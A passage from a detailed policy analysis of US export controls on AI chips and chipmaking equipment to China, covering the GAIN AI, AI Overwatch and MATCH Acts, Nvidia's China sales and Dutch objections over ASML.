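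Supporters also doubt that the United States can sell chips to Chinese companies without helping the Chinese military. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" aims to put commercial advances in fields such as chips and AI to military use. The Congressional Research Service notes that Chinese industrial policies blur the line between military and civilian organizations, and that BIS has had trouble inspecting licensed buyers in China. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that sellers' certifications under the H200 policy would be hard to verify, since a buyer can move chips after they enter the country.

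McGuire draws the strictest conclusion from this, arguing that no policy that permits sales can be "simultaneously permissive, implementable, enforceable, and protective of US national security." Nvidia has said the Chinese military does not buy its chips, though a university with close military ties bought H200s in October 2026.

Supporters of strict controls think the possibility of military use is serious enough to justify refusing the sale, even though the difficulty of checking how the chips are used does not show how many the military would use or how much it would gain from them. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has compared chip exports to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea." The comparison assumes that advanced AI is a strategic weapon. Someone who does not accept this would see an H200 that runs a shopping service as an ordinary product with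 some risk of misuse.

The case for a ban also depends on what China would do without American chips. Those who want to sell mainly reply that sales might preserve the American lead in the long run by keeping Huawei weak. Supporters of controls answer that China will pursue its own chips either way and that sales help it in the meantime. Representative Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, wants to "starve China of the compute they need to compete." The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* (2025) includes that statement and similar ones from John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, and other Republicans.

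Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, also makes an economic argument, which would apply even if no chip ever reached China's military. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Banks, Warren Introduce AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), she warns that China takes exported American technology, "copies it, and puts us out of business."

### American buyers first

A second argument is that chip factories and memory makers have limited capacity, so a chip sold to China may be one that an American company does not get. FDD Action argues that American firms should not have to wait behind customers in rival countries.

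The argument that sales to China take chips from American buyers depends on a shortage. If Nvidia could fill every American order, selling to China would not hurt American buyers, though the security objection would be just as strong. The H200 policy already requires sellers to certify that their exports will not delay American orders, so the remaining dispute is largely about who should check this and what should happen if the seller is wrong.

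The supply argument appeals to companies that buy chips. Microsoft supported the GAIN AI Act, which would have put American customers first, while Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it, according to Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025). AI developers also compete with the Chinese firms that would use the chips, so they have a commercial interest in the restrictions they defend on security grounds. Amodei has lobbied in person, meeting Warren and Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee in February 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026).

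Most of the industry opposes the current bills. An industry group whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google urged Congress in September 2026 to leave the chip-tracking bill out of the defense package. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) names Anthropic as the notable exception among major AI companies.

### How far to go

Supporters of controls disagree about how much China should be able to buy. McGuire wants to ban all AI chip exports to China. Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican and former chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, also thinks the sales should be illegal. "We are arming China by selling these chips," McCaul told Fox News, according to RadarOnline's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026).

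Most of the lawmakers behind the current bills would ban Blackwell-class chips but let BIS consider licenses for the H200, which is one generation older. If that limit on computing power stays fixed, the gap between the best chip China can legally buy and the best chip on the market will grow with each new product. Nvidia has already moved on from Blackwell to its Vera Rubin chips, which puts the H200 two generations behind.

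The Biden administration's 2023 thresholds allowed exports of the H20, a chip for running models. The Senate bill that Warren and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced in April 2026 would ban chips based only on their computing power and performance density, so the ban would not cover a new chip with the H20's specifications. That chip would still need a license, because the bill requires one for any data-center AI chip with a memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, far less than the H20's.

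Others focus on loopholes in the existing rules. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, published by the conservative American Enterprise Institute, Scissors and Wong (2026) argue that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while protecting these loopholes for China.

### The GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act was an attempt to put the supply argument into law. Senator Banks led it, and in October 2025 the Senate voted 77 to 20 to pass a defense bill that included it (Washington Technology, *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*, 2025). Banks, Warren and four other senators introduced a stand-alone version in November.

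That version, U.S. Congress' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), would have required a seller to offer chips to American customers before applying to export them to China or another embargoed country. The seller would have had to advertise the chips, wait at least 15 business days for American buyers to request them, and give preference to any buyer who then took real steps toward a purchase. It would also have had to certify that it had no backlog of American orders, did not expect the sale to cause one in the next 12 months, and was not offering foreign customers better terms. BIS would have had to refuse any application without these certifications.

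Under the bill's strict definition, a single documented American order that the seller could not fill within normal delivery times counted as a backlog. Orders for comparable chips made with similar production lines or supplies also counted, so a shortage of Blackwells could have blocked sales of the H200. During a shortage, the bill would have worked much like a ban. Once supply caught up, it would have added no new restriction on even the most powerful chips, though BIS could still have refused a license under its own rules.

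The bill would also have let American cloud companies that met security and ownership standards install their own chips in most foreign countries without a license, as long as they kept the majority of their computing power in the United States.

In September 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, urged Senate Republicans to drop the GAIN AI Act. Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reports that the administration feared the act would undermine its plan to spread American chips around the world and conflict with its recent deals on sales to China. The House defense bill had no equivalent, and negotiators left the act out of the final text in December.

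A year later, on December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that the highest-end chips should go to American companies. Banks replied that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight a bill that would have done that, Eastland reports. Huang said he was not familiar with the bill's details.

### The AI Overwatch Act

Representative Brian Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act on December 18, 2025, ten days after Trump announced the H200 policy. Its supporters were concerned about who makes export decisions as well as the decisions themselves. The administration had changed its position on the H20 twice in a year, amid trade talks with Beijing, and supporters did not want it to bargain over security controls.

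The procedure in Mast's bill, the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), comes from the 1976 law on arms sales. BIS would have to send each proposed license for an advanced AI chip to two congressional committees at least 30 days before approving it. Congress could block the sale by joint resolution, but overriding a presidential veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. According to Khawam, members have introduced about 300 such resolutions against arms sales, and none has blocked a sale.

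The certifications might have been a greater obstacle. BIS would have to certify that it had enforceable ways to ensure that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, even indirectly. It is hard to see how an official could certify that for Alibaba or Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as companies with military ties. BIS would also have to certify that the sale would not reduce the chip supply for American buyers or the American lead in total computing power. The bill canceled existing licenses and froze new ones until the administration gave Congress a strategy on chip sales.

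On January 21, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a tougher version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, which added an outright ban, with no waivers, on chips more powerful than the H200. The Senate version, U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), set the limit at a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000, or a performance density of 21 for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600. The B200 exceeds both limits, and the H200 exceeds neither.

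The Senate version also banned most new chips that Nvidia might design to fit just under the limit. It covered any data-center AI chip first marketed after January 1, 2026, with a TPP of 4,800 or more, which is less than a third of the H200's. Supporters of controls had worried about such a chip since 2025, when Nvidia was developing the B30A, a Blackwell-based chip for China that was more powerful than the H100 (MacKenzie, *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*).

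The Senate version dropped the joint resolution. Mast tried to restore it in June with an amendment to the House defense bill, but the House passed its bill without comparable chip provisions (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The Senate's text therefore became the main basis for negotiation. In July, Banks got a milder version into the Senate defense bill.

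| Bill | H200-class chips | Blackwell-class chips | Role of Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act, November 2025 | License only if American buyers come first | Same | None |
| AI Overwatch Act, House, December 2025 | License after notice and three certifications | Same | 30 days to block by joint resolution |
| AI Overwatch Act, Senate, April 2026 | License after notice and four certifications | Banned | 30 days' notice |
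| AI Overwatch Act, Senate defense bill, July 2026 | License after certification | Banned for 18 months | Receives the certification |

The July version required less of BIS. The agency would have to certify that exports of less advanced chips would not undermine American supply, violate existing rules on buyers and uses, or give unauthorized users remote access, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Certifying that a sale follows existing rules is much easier than certifying that the buyer will never help the military. Banks presented the bill as a way to write Trump's own restrictions into law, which made it harder for the administration to oppose.

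Eastland reports that the version negotiators accepted in December keeps the Blackwell ban for at least 18 months and includes provisions to stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced chips remotely in foreign data centers. The administration already refuses to let China buy Blackwells, so the ban's immediate effect would be to stop it from reversing that policy. The bill could also bind future administrations, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. But if the president signed it in December 2026 and the ban lasted only 18 months from that date, the ban would expire in June 2028, about seven months before Trump's term ends.

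## The case for selling chips to China

The Trump administration will not let China buy Blackwell chips, but in six months it approved nearly 880,000 less powerful chips for Chinese buyers. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler defended the policy in January 2026, arguing that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?*, 2026). Nvidia, AMD and some Washington analysts also favor sales.

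Supporters of chip sales assume that China will find enough computing power with or without American chips. In late 2025, after the White House blocked Nvidia's B30A, Jensen Huang told the *Financial Times* that China "will win" the AI race. According to The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia's downsized AI chip*, he reasoned that subsidized electricity lets Chinese companies run less efficient domestic chips and stay competitive. If so, refusing to sell raises China's costs and slows it somewhat, while the United States loses income and influence over Chinese developers.

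Advocates disagree about which chips to sell. Huang said in December 2025 that China would not accept degraded chips and that Nvidia should offer the most competitive ones it could (Los Angeles Times, *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?*, 2025). Nvidia asked to sell Blackwells, but the administration did not agree (Mathur, *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*, 2026). The administration would allow sales of only older chips, which give Chinese developers less reason to stay with Nvidia.

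### Dependence on American software

Nvidia's chips come with CUDA, a software platform that runs only on Nvidia hardware. Many developers write in frameworks that work on several kinds of chip, but engineers have to tune a large model for a particular chip to make it run fast. A company that moves to Huawei's chips has to redo that work. Having to do it again discourages the company from returning to Nvidia, so reopening the market later might not win back the customers that export controls drove away.

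The argument also concerns users outside China. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, release models that anyone can download. If they tune those models for Nvidia chips first, companies in other countries have a reason to buy Nvidia too. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025), Nvidia was advertising in December 2025 how much faster a Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, ran on its Blackwell servers. In a 2026 filing, Nvidia warned investors that demand for its products could fall if developers deploy open models on competitors' platforms.

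Huang has said that China has about half of the world's AI researchers and argued that American technology should support their work, to "help make the American tech stack the global standard" (Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates* (2025)). The "stack" is chips, software and models. A few months earlier, he had said that half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese, according to PC Gamer's *'China is right behind us'*. The two claims differ because many Chinese researchers work in the United States, where export controls do not stop them from using Nvidia chips.

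Some analysts outside the industry share the concern. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that controls have sped up Chinese efforts to "design out" American technology by finding other suppliers and to "design around" it by inventing alternatives.

If the dependence argument is right, Chinese companies that can buy American chips will likely keep buying them and optimizing their models for them, even as domestic chips improve. Companies that lose access will likely switch to Huawei and stay with it after American sales resume. Evidence that developers were leaving Nvidia while they could still buy its best chips would count against the argument.

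Parts of the argument are also in tension. Huang says that restrictions have not slowed China's progress in AI, which suggests that Chinese developers can manage without American chips. If so, their dependence on those chips gives Washington little power over them. If they instead need the chips badly enough for a cutoff to hurt, selling the chips must help Chinese AI. Advocates can answer that the chips save Chinese developers money and engineering effort without determining how far they get. That would keep the developers buying American chips, but it is a weaker claim than saying that sales give the United States control over China's AI industry.

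### A protected market for Huawei

Chip companies spend heavily before they can sell their first chip, so every additional sale lowers the average cost. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that wants chip controls kept to a minimum, uses this point in *Export Controls Shrink the Global Markets U.S. Semiconductors Need to Survive* (2023) to explain why American firms need large markets. More sales would help Huawei in the same way. If controls remove Nvidia from China, Huawei gains customers such as Alibaba, earns money to design better chips, and can then offer them in other countries.

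Nvidia used this argument against its critics in January 2026, accusing them of "unintentionally promoting the interests of foreign competitors on U.S. entity lists," according to Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China*. The argument also won at the White House, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang's Congress grilling*.

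The argument depends on what limits Huawei's sales. If Huawei has spare capacity and too few customers, shutting Nvidia out of China helps it immediately. If Huawei already sells every chip its factories can make, shutting Nvidia out leaves Chinese buyers short of chips and adds little to Huawei's sales in the near term, though it may still persuade Huawei and its suppliers to build more factories. If advocates are right, Huawei's sales and production should grow faster when Nvidia is shut out than when it can sell, and Huawei should later win large orders outside China.

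### Chips as a bargaining tool

The administration has also used export controls in trade talks. In May 2025, BIS told American makers of chip-design software that they needed licenses to sell to China. In July it dropped the requirement after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American firms, according to the Congressional Research Service. Chinese chip designers relied on American software, so the threat of losing it gave the United States leverage.

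The episode supports the idea that dependence creates leverage, but China had leverage too, since the United States mainly recovered a supply of magnets that China had restricted. Former US officials object that the administration is trading security decisions for trade concessions or revenue, after Washington spent years rejecting Chinese attempts to negotiate on those terms. A control that the government might lift for a better trade deal is also harder to present to allies as a security measure.

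If chips are a good bargaining tool, approving sales should bring lasting concessions that Washington could not get otherwise. The H200 is an awkward case because Beijing restricted imports of the chip after Trump personally told Xi Jinping that Nvidia could sell it. Permission to sell a chip gives Washington little leverage if the other government does not want it.

### What Nvidia has earned in China

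In August 2025 Huang estimated that China could be a $50 billion opportunity for Nvidia that year and that the market would grow by about 50 percent a year, which would bring it to $75 billion in 2026. Huang has an obvious interest in a high number, but Chinese buyers did want the chips. By December 2025 they had ordered more than 2 million H200s at about $27,000 each, according to a Reuters report cited by Fox Business. Those orders would have been worth about $54 billion, but Nvidia had only about 700,000 of the chips in stock.

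Actual sales were much lower. Nvidia's revenue from customers based in China, including Hong Kong, was $25.0 billion in the year to January 2025, or 19 percent of its total, according to the *Segment Information* in its annual report. It fell to $19.7 billion, or 9 percent, the following year. Nearly half of that came in the first quarter, before the license requirement for the H20 had much effect.

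The published quarterly figures do not all count the same sales:

| Quarter | Sales to China | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| February–April 2025 | $9.7 billion | All products, by customer's headquarters |
| May–July 2025 | $2.8 billion | All products, by billing location |
| August–October 2025 | about $50 million | H20 only |
| February–April 2026 | $4.55 billion | All products, by customer's headquarters |
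| May–July 2026 | near zero | Chips for Chinese data centers |
| August–October 2026 | $2.4 billion | Licensed Hopper data-center products |

Nvidia's China revenue for February to April 2025 was $9.7 billion counted by customers' headquarters, but $5.5 billion counted by billing location. The headquarters count can include chips that Chinese companies use abroad. None of the $4.55 billion for February to April 2026 came from licensed H200s, which had not yet earned Nvidia any revenue.

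The $2.4 billion for August to October 2026 came from sales of what Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, called licensed "Hopper" products. That generation includes the H200 and the H20, and Nvidia has not said how much each contributed, so press descriptions of the sales as all H200s, or all less advanced chips, go beyond what Nvidia has said. The sales were about 2 percent of Nvidia's $115.8 billion revenue for the quarter. In November, Kress said Nvidia was no longer shipping these products to China.

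### What controls cost American suppliers

Advocates argue that sales to China pay for American research. Kress told investors in 2025 that "every licensed sale we make will benefit the U.S. economy" (Fortune (2025)). If lost sales hurt innovation, research spending should fall or grow more slowly at the companies that lose the most business in China.

There is little sign that Nvidia has needed sales to China to fund its research during the AI boom. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, its net income was $65.3 billion and its operating expenses, which include research, were $9.2 billion, according to Nvidia (2026). It also returned $28.1 billion to shareholders. It could have paid for much more research without selling anything to China. The argument is stronger for companies that have less cash or fewer other buyers, and it would be stronger if demand outside China weakened.

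*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a New York Fed study revised in 2025, provides the most detailed evidence on such companies. It examines what happened to American suppliers when BIS put their Chinese customers on the Entity List or two related lists. It compares them with American companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customers.

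Across 250 listings between 2010 and 2022, the stocks of 156 suppliers fell by about 2.5 percent more than standard market models predicted, measured from ten days before each announcement to 20 days after. The drop cost the average supplier $857 million in market value and all of them together $130 billion. The suppliers' revenue, profitability and employment also fell, but their capital spending did not fall significantly.

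Suppliers cut back further than the law required. They ended relationships with unlisted Chinese customers 50 to 75 percent more often than the comparison firms did and formed new Chinese relationships 60 to 68 percent less often. The economists think suppliers feared that unlisted customers would pass goods on to listed ones or end up on a list themselves. In the three years after a listing, suppliers did not replace the lost business with new customers at home or in friendly countries.

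The lasting damage was probably less than $130 billion. In a later study, Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli found that the affected stocks recovered. They suggest that investment funds had finished selling, or that investors now demanded higher returns for holding the shares. Either could be true without a permanent loss of profits. The original study also mostly covers listings that predate the AI chip rules, and many of the suppliers sold other kinds of electronics and machinery.

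*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a European Commission study, uses monthly trade data from January 2017 to August 2024 to compare products that the United States had restricted with products and destinations it had not. American chip exports to China in the restricted categories fell by 21 percent, about the same effect as an export tax of 4 to 7 percent. American exports of chipmaking equipment did not change significantly, while other countries sold China much more of it.

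Chip exports to China from other countries rose at first but fell after about eight months, so sellers in those countries did not permanently take over the American trade. The study's trade data exclude sales within China, however, so it cannot show how much business went to Huawei.

There are only projections for a larger cutoff. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) models American companies losing all their chip sales to China, using 2024 as the base year. They would lose $77 billion in revenue, and since the industry spends 17.7 percent of its revenue on research, research spending would fall by about $14 billion. The industry would support 80,000 fewer jobs. If companies lost a quarter of their Chinese sales, which is closer to the current policy, revenue would fall by $19 billion and research spending by about $3 billion.

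ITIF assumes that companies do not sell the chips to anyone else, which is unrealistic during a shortage. When the November 2026 rule on rented computing power came out, the investment bank Jefferies forecast that it could cut Nvidia's data-center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the next year. Kress replied that the order backlog was so large that the rule would not affect total revenue, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

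ITIF's estimates also give limited support to the claim that controls mainly help Huawei. Chinese companies would gain $9 billion of the $77 billion in lost sales, or 12 percent, and South Korean companies would gain more than twice as much. But ITIF allocated the lost sales in proportion to each country's share of the world market in 2022, which leaves out any extra help Beijing gives its own firms.

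Studies disagree on how the controls have affected innovation. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined research spending, patents and earnings calls at 30 leading chip companies in the United States and allied countries since 2017, and found no substantial evidence of harm, though the AI boom could have hidden some damage. Bonnet and colleagues cite other research that found less innovation among American suppliers of restricted products and more among the Chinese firms that had relied on them.

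The costs can also spread beyond the restricted goods. *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, examines the controls the United States placed on exports to Russia in 2014. Affected American companies then exported less of their other products and less to other countries, and their average payroll fell.

### Beijing's refusals

The main objection to the case for sales is that Beijing has discouraged purchases even when Washington allowed them. In November 2026, around 600,000 H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, according to a Reuters report cited by Financial Express. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

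The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $27,000 each, the chips would be worth about $16 billion, nearly seven times the Hopper sales Nvidia reported for the quarter. Either Nvidia had not counted most of the chips as sales, or the estimate is too high.

Chinese companies wanted the chips, but their government restrained them from buying. The companies do depend on Nvidia, but the government can override that dependence. Huang's explanation is that China refuses degraded chips. That fits the H20 but not the H200, which Nvidia sells in the same form in the United States. Advocates could still argue that the H200 is two generations old, and that years of American restrictions taught Beijing not to rely on American suppliers. Offering China Nvidia's newest chips would test these arguments, but the administration has ruled that out.

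Opponents of chip sales point out that China adopted its plan to build a world-leading chip industry in 2014, eight years before the AI chip controls. The Congressional Research Service notes that Chinese policy restricts foreign companies' access to the market as domestic firms become more capable. On that view, sales would keep Chinese developers on American chips only until Huawei could supply replacements.

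### Nvidia's change of position

On November 30, 2026, a day before Huang was due to face House investigators behind closed doors, Nvidia said it trusted Congress and the administration to set "appropriate limits" on the types and quantities of chips exported to countries of concern, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. Reuters, in a report carried by The Standard, called this a notable shift for a company that had long resisted tighter controls.

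Nvidia also said it had always supported "first and best access" to leading chips for American and allied customers. Huang had said much the same about American companies a year earlier, while Nvidia was lobbying against the GAIN AI Act. Nvidia's willingness to let the government decide how much it can sell was new. It also backed legislation on remote access to chips, although it had warned in July that the proposed rules could have "a material impact on our business."

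At the Senate hearing on December 3, Huang said that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics" (KIOS, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*, 2026). He also said that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's job is to "comply fully" (Global Times, *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy*, 2026). Both remarks are consistent with the argument that sales to China serve American interests, and Nvidia has not said which limits it would consider appropriate.

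Nvidia was under heavy political pressure, and it was giving up little by accepting limits. Its forecast for the quarter already assumed no data-center sales to China, and other customers were ordering more chips than it could supply. The limits would cost Nvidia far more if that demand weakened and it needed the $50 billion market Huang had described.

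## The case for rules shared with allies, and the allies' objections

The main sellers of advanced AI chips are American or Chinese, so a US ban on chip sales leaves Chinese buyers few other suppliers. In chipmaking equipment, however, the American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research compete with Japan's Tokyo Electron for many orders, and the Dutch company ASML dominates lithography. When BIS refuses a license for an American machine, a Chinese factory can often buy a similar one from an allied country.

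American toolmakers and many members of Congress want the allies to close that gap by adopting the same rules. The MATCH Act, one of the three chip bills in the 2026 defense package, would give allied governments a deadline to do so and then apply US rules to their companies. The Dutch government is trying to stop it, with support from other European governments and the European Commission.

### Two meanings of "multilateral"

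Suppose a Chinese factory orders a $20 million etching machine from Lam and BIS refuses the license. If Tokyo Electron makes a comparable machine and Japan permits the export, the factory can buy that one instead. It loses some time testing the substitute, but China's chip production barely changes. Lam loses the $20 million sale and years of income from parts and repairs, both of which go to Tokyo Electron.

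The case for shared rules is weaker where American companies have no close foreign competitor. Refusing a sale then loses the American company just as much revenue, but the Chinese factory cannot easily buy a comparable machine elsewhere. No American company sells EUV lithography machines, so the United States has no seller to restrict. During Trump's first term, a Chinese customer was due to receive an EUV machine with too little American content for Washington to block. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the matter with the Dutch prime minister, and the Dutch let the export license lapse, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a newsletter essay by Amuse on X that opposes the bill.

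Companies that ask for "multilateral" controls may want allied governments to tighten their rules to match the American ones, or they may want the United States to delay new rules until its allies adopt them too. Either approach would put American and foreign toolmakers on equal terms, and the two conflict only when an ally refuses to cooperate. Getting matching rules then requires Washington to put pressure on that ally, while waiting for the ally means leaving American rules unchanged, which lets China keep buying from both American and foreign toolmakers.

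The sponsors of the MATCH Act want the allies to tighten their export controls. The office of Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, describes "multilateral gaps" that let allied firms sell Chinese companies tools and servicing that American firms may not supply. The lead Senate sponsor, Nebraska Republican Pete Ricketts, warns that American toolmakers are losing Chinese sales to those firms.

The trade associations are closer to asking Washington to wait. On October 16, 2026, the chip-equipment association SEMI, the National Association of Manufacturers and the National Foreign Trade Council urged Senate leaders to reconsider the export-control amendments to the defense bill. According to Amuse on X's summary of their letter, they warned that technical definitions written into law go out of date, and that rigid restrictions would damage cooperation with allies and encourage Chinese substitutes.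 Some of SEMI's members are foreign toolmakers, so it also has little reason to support a bill that would bring them under US rules.

### The MATCH Act's timetable

MATCH stands for Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced the House bill on April 2, 2026, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 36 votes to 8 on April 22, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). Ricketts and Kim introduced a Senate version on April 13 with a Republican and a Democratic colleague. Negotiators have not released the final text, so only the earlier versions show how the law might work, and they differ on some important points.

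Under the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), talks with allied governments would begin as soon as the bill became law. BIS and the State Department would have 60 days to give Congress a list of the machines and Chinese plants that the rules should cover. Within 90 days, they would brief Congress on the talks, name the countries that had not agreed, and assess what incentives might persuade them.

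By day 150, the Commerce Department would have to restrict all covered equipment made in the United States. For each allied country that makes such equipment, BIS and the State Department would also have to certify either that the country had adopted controls with the same practical effect, or that diplomacy had failed and more delay would materially undermine US national security. They could extend the certification deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the country was taking concrete and verifiable steps toward matching controls. If they certified that diplomacy had failed, Commerce would have to apply US rules to that country's equipment.

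The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) set the same schedule but would expire after five years. The House committee then gave the allies more time, and Baumgartner kept the longer schedule in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a version he filed for the defense bill in June. The table assumes that the president signs the bill on December 18, 2026.

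| Step | April 2026 bills | June 2026 House text |
|---|---|---|
| List of machines and plants | Day 60: February 16, 2027 | Day 90: March 18, 2027 |
| Update to Congress on the talks | Day 90: March 18, 2027 | Day 120: April 17, 2027 |
| Deadline for allies | Day 150: May 17, 2027 | Day 240: August 15, 2027 |
| Deadline with the one extension | Day 240: August 15, 2027 | Day 300: October 14, 2027 |
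| Expiry | House: December 18, 2031; Senate: none | December 18, 2031 |

Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports that allies would have eight months, which fits either the June House text or the April bills with the full extension.

The House and Senate versions differ in what triggers US controls on allied companies. In the House versions, Commerce must impose them unless officials certify that every allied supplier country has complied. In the Senate version, Commerce has to impose them only if officials certify that diplomacy has failed. An administration that did not want a fight with the Netherlands could ignore the Senate version's deadline and keep talking, and Commerce would have no duty to restrict ASML until the certification came.

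The schedule could also put American toolmakers at a temporary disadvantage. The Senate bill's extension applies to the certification about allies but not to the deadline for restricting American equipment. American companies could therefore face new limits from May 17, 2027, while foreign competitors sold under their own governments' looser rules until August 15. The June House text could leave a similar 60-day gap, but it also provides that nothing in it directs officials to impose unilateral controls that allies do not match in practice. That clause comes close to meeting companies' request that the United States wait for its allies.

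### How US rules would reach a Dutch machine

The December 2024 rules already cover many foreign machines because they contain American technology, but BIS exempted 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. The MATCH Act would in effect let the United States withdraw that exemption from a country that missed the deadline. If the Netherlands lost its exemption, ASML would need an American license as well as a Dutch one to send a covered machine to SMIC, and BIS would have to refuse the American license.

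Commerce could also restrict components. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which the committee approved in April, would direct officials to consider deep ultraviolet light sources, optics and lasers as possible chokepoints. ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes such light sources in San Diego, and Commerce could restrict their use in machines for China. The amendment would also have BIS write to the heads of foreign toolmakers to explain the new rules and the penalties for breaking them.

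A country could later get the US controls lifted by adopting equivalent ones. If it then weakened its own controls, Commerce would have 60 days to put the US controls back.

### Machines, plants and exemptions

The bill covers chipmaking machines and components that China and the other countries of concern, such as Russia and Iran, cannot make in volume at the standard of the market leader. The Senate version defines volume as enough to meet 75 percent of demand from those countries. Under that version, a Chinese machine meets the standard if advanced chipmakers elsewhere would be as willing to use it as the leading brand, considering cost, speed, reliability and precision. Both April bills apply this test as of the date of enactment, so a machine could stay on the list even after a Chinese company learned to make it.

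The April bills also require officials to include certain machines regardless of that test's result. The most important are DUV immersion lithography machines, which put water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. SMIC uses immersion machines from ASML and Nikon in its 7-nanometer production. The other required machines are tools that make the vertical connections in stacked memory, etchers that work at very low temperatures, and machines that deposit cobalt. The House later dropped the low-temperature etchers from its list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*.

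Controls on these machines would cover all of China. Dutch rules already require licenses for some immersion models, but under the bill, officials would refuse licenses for every model, even for sales to a Chinese factory that makes only simple chips for cars.

Plants that make advanced chips, or belong to certain companies, would face a much wider ban covering any product that US law can reach, which could include a Japanese pump with one chip in its controls. The Senate version names SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. It also covers every Chinese toolmaker, which would make it harder for the toolmakers to build substitutes from foreign parts. Any business with a joint venture or research agreement with a listed company is covered too. The original House bill also covered plants that a listed company had ever owned. The June House text dropped the research partners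 and past ownership, and it no longer named Huawei or Hua Hong, though their plants would still be covered if they made advanced chips.

The bill exempts foreign-owned plants in China from the countrywide ban if they existed on the date of enactment. Samsung and SK Hynix could therefore keep buying immersion machines for their existing memory plants there. The exemption lasts only while a company based outside the countries of concern, which include China, owns and operates the plant.

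### From a ban on servicing to a license

The bill's definition of servicing covers installation, repairs, software updates, staff training and advice given over the internet. A ban on new sales alone would take years to have much effect, because Chinese companies have bought many machines ahead of tighter rules. According to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. Without ASML's maintenance, the share of usable chips from Chinese factories would be falling within 12 to 18 months.

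The April bills required a license to service equipment at any covered plant and directed officials to refuse it. Eastland reports that under the negotiators' changes, companies such as ASML will need US permission to service restricted machines but will not face an outright ban. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmakers amend new restrictions on Chinese chipmakers* describes much the same change in April, when the House committee dropped the presumption that officials would refuse licenses.

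The concession's value to ASML depends on how many licenses BIS grants. IO+ reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, estimated a full servicing ban would cost the company 14 to 15 percent of its revenue. ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its sales this year, so the estimate probably includes lost machine sales too.

The Dutch government rejected the US compromise on the MATCH Act. On December 4, 2026, trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma confirmed that it still wanted to stop the bill and would look for ways to resist its application if it passed, according to Trading Center's *ASML, l'Olanda respinge il compromesso USA sul MATCH Act*. A license requirement does not resolve the main Dutch complaint, because an American official would still decide whether a Dutch engineer could repair a Dutch machine.

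### Sovereignty

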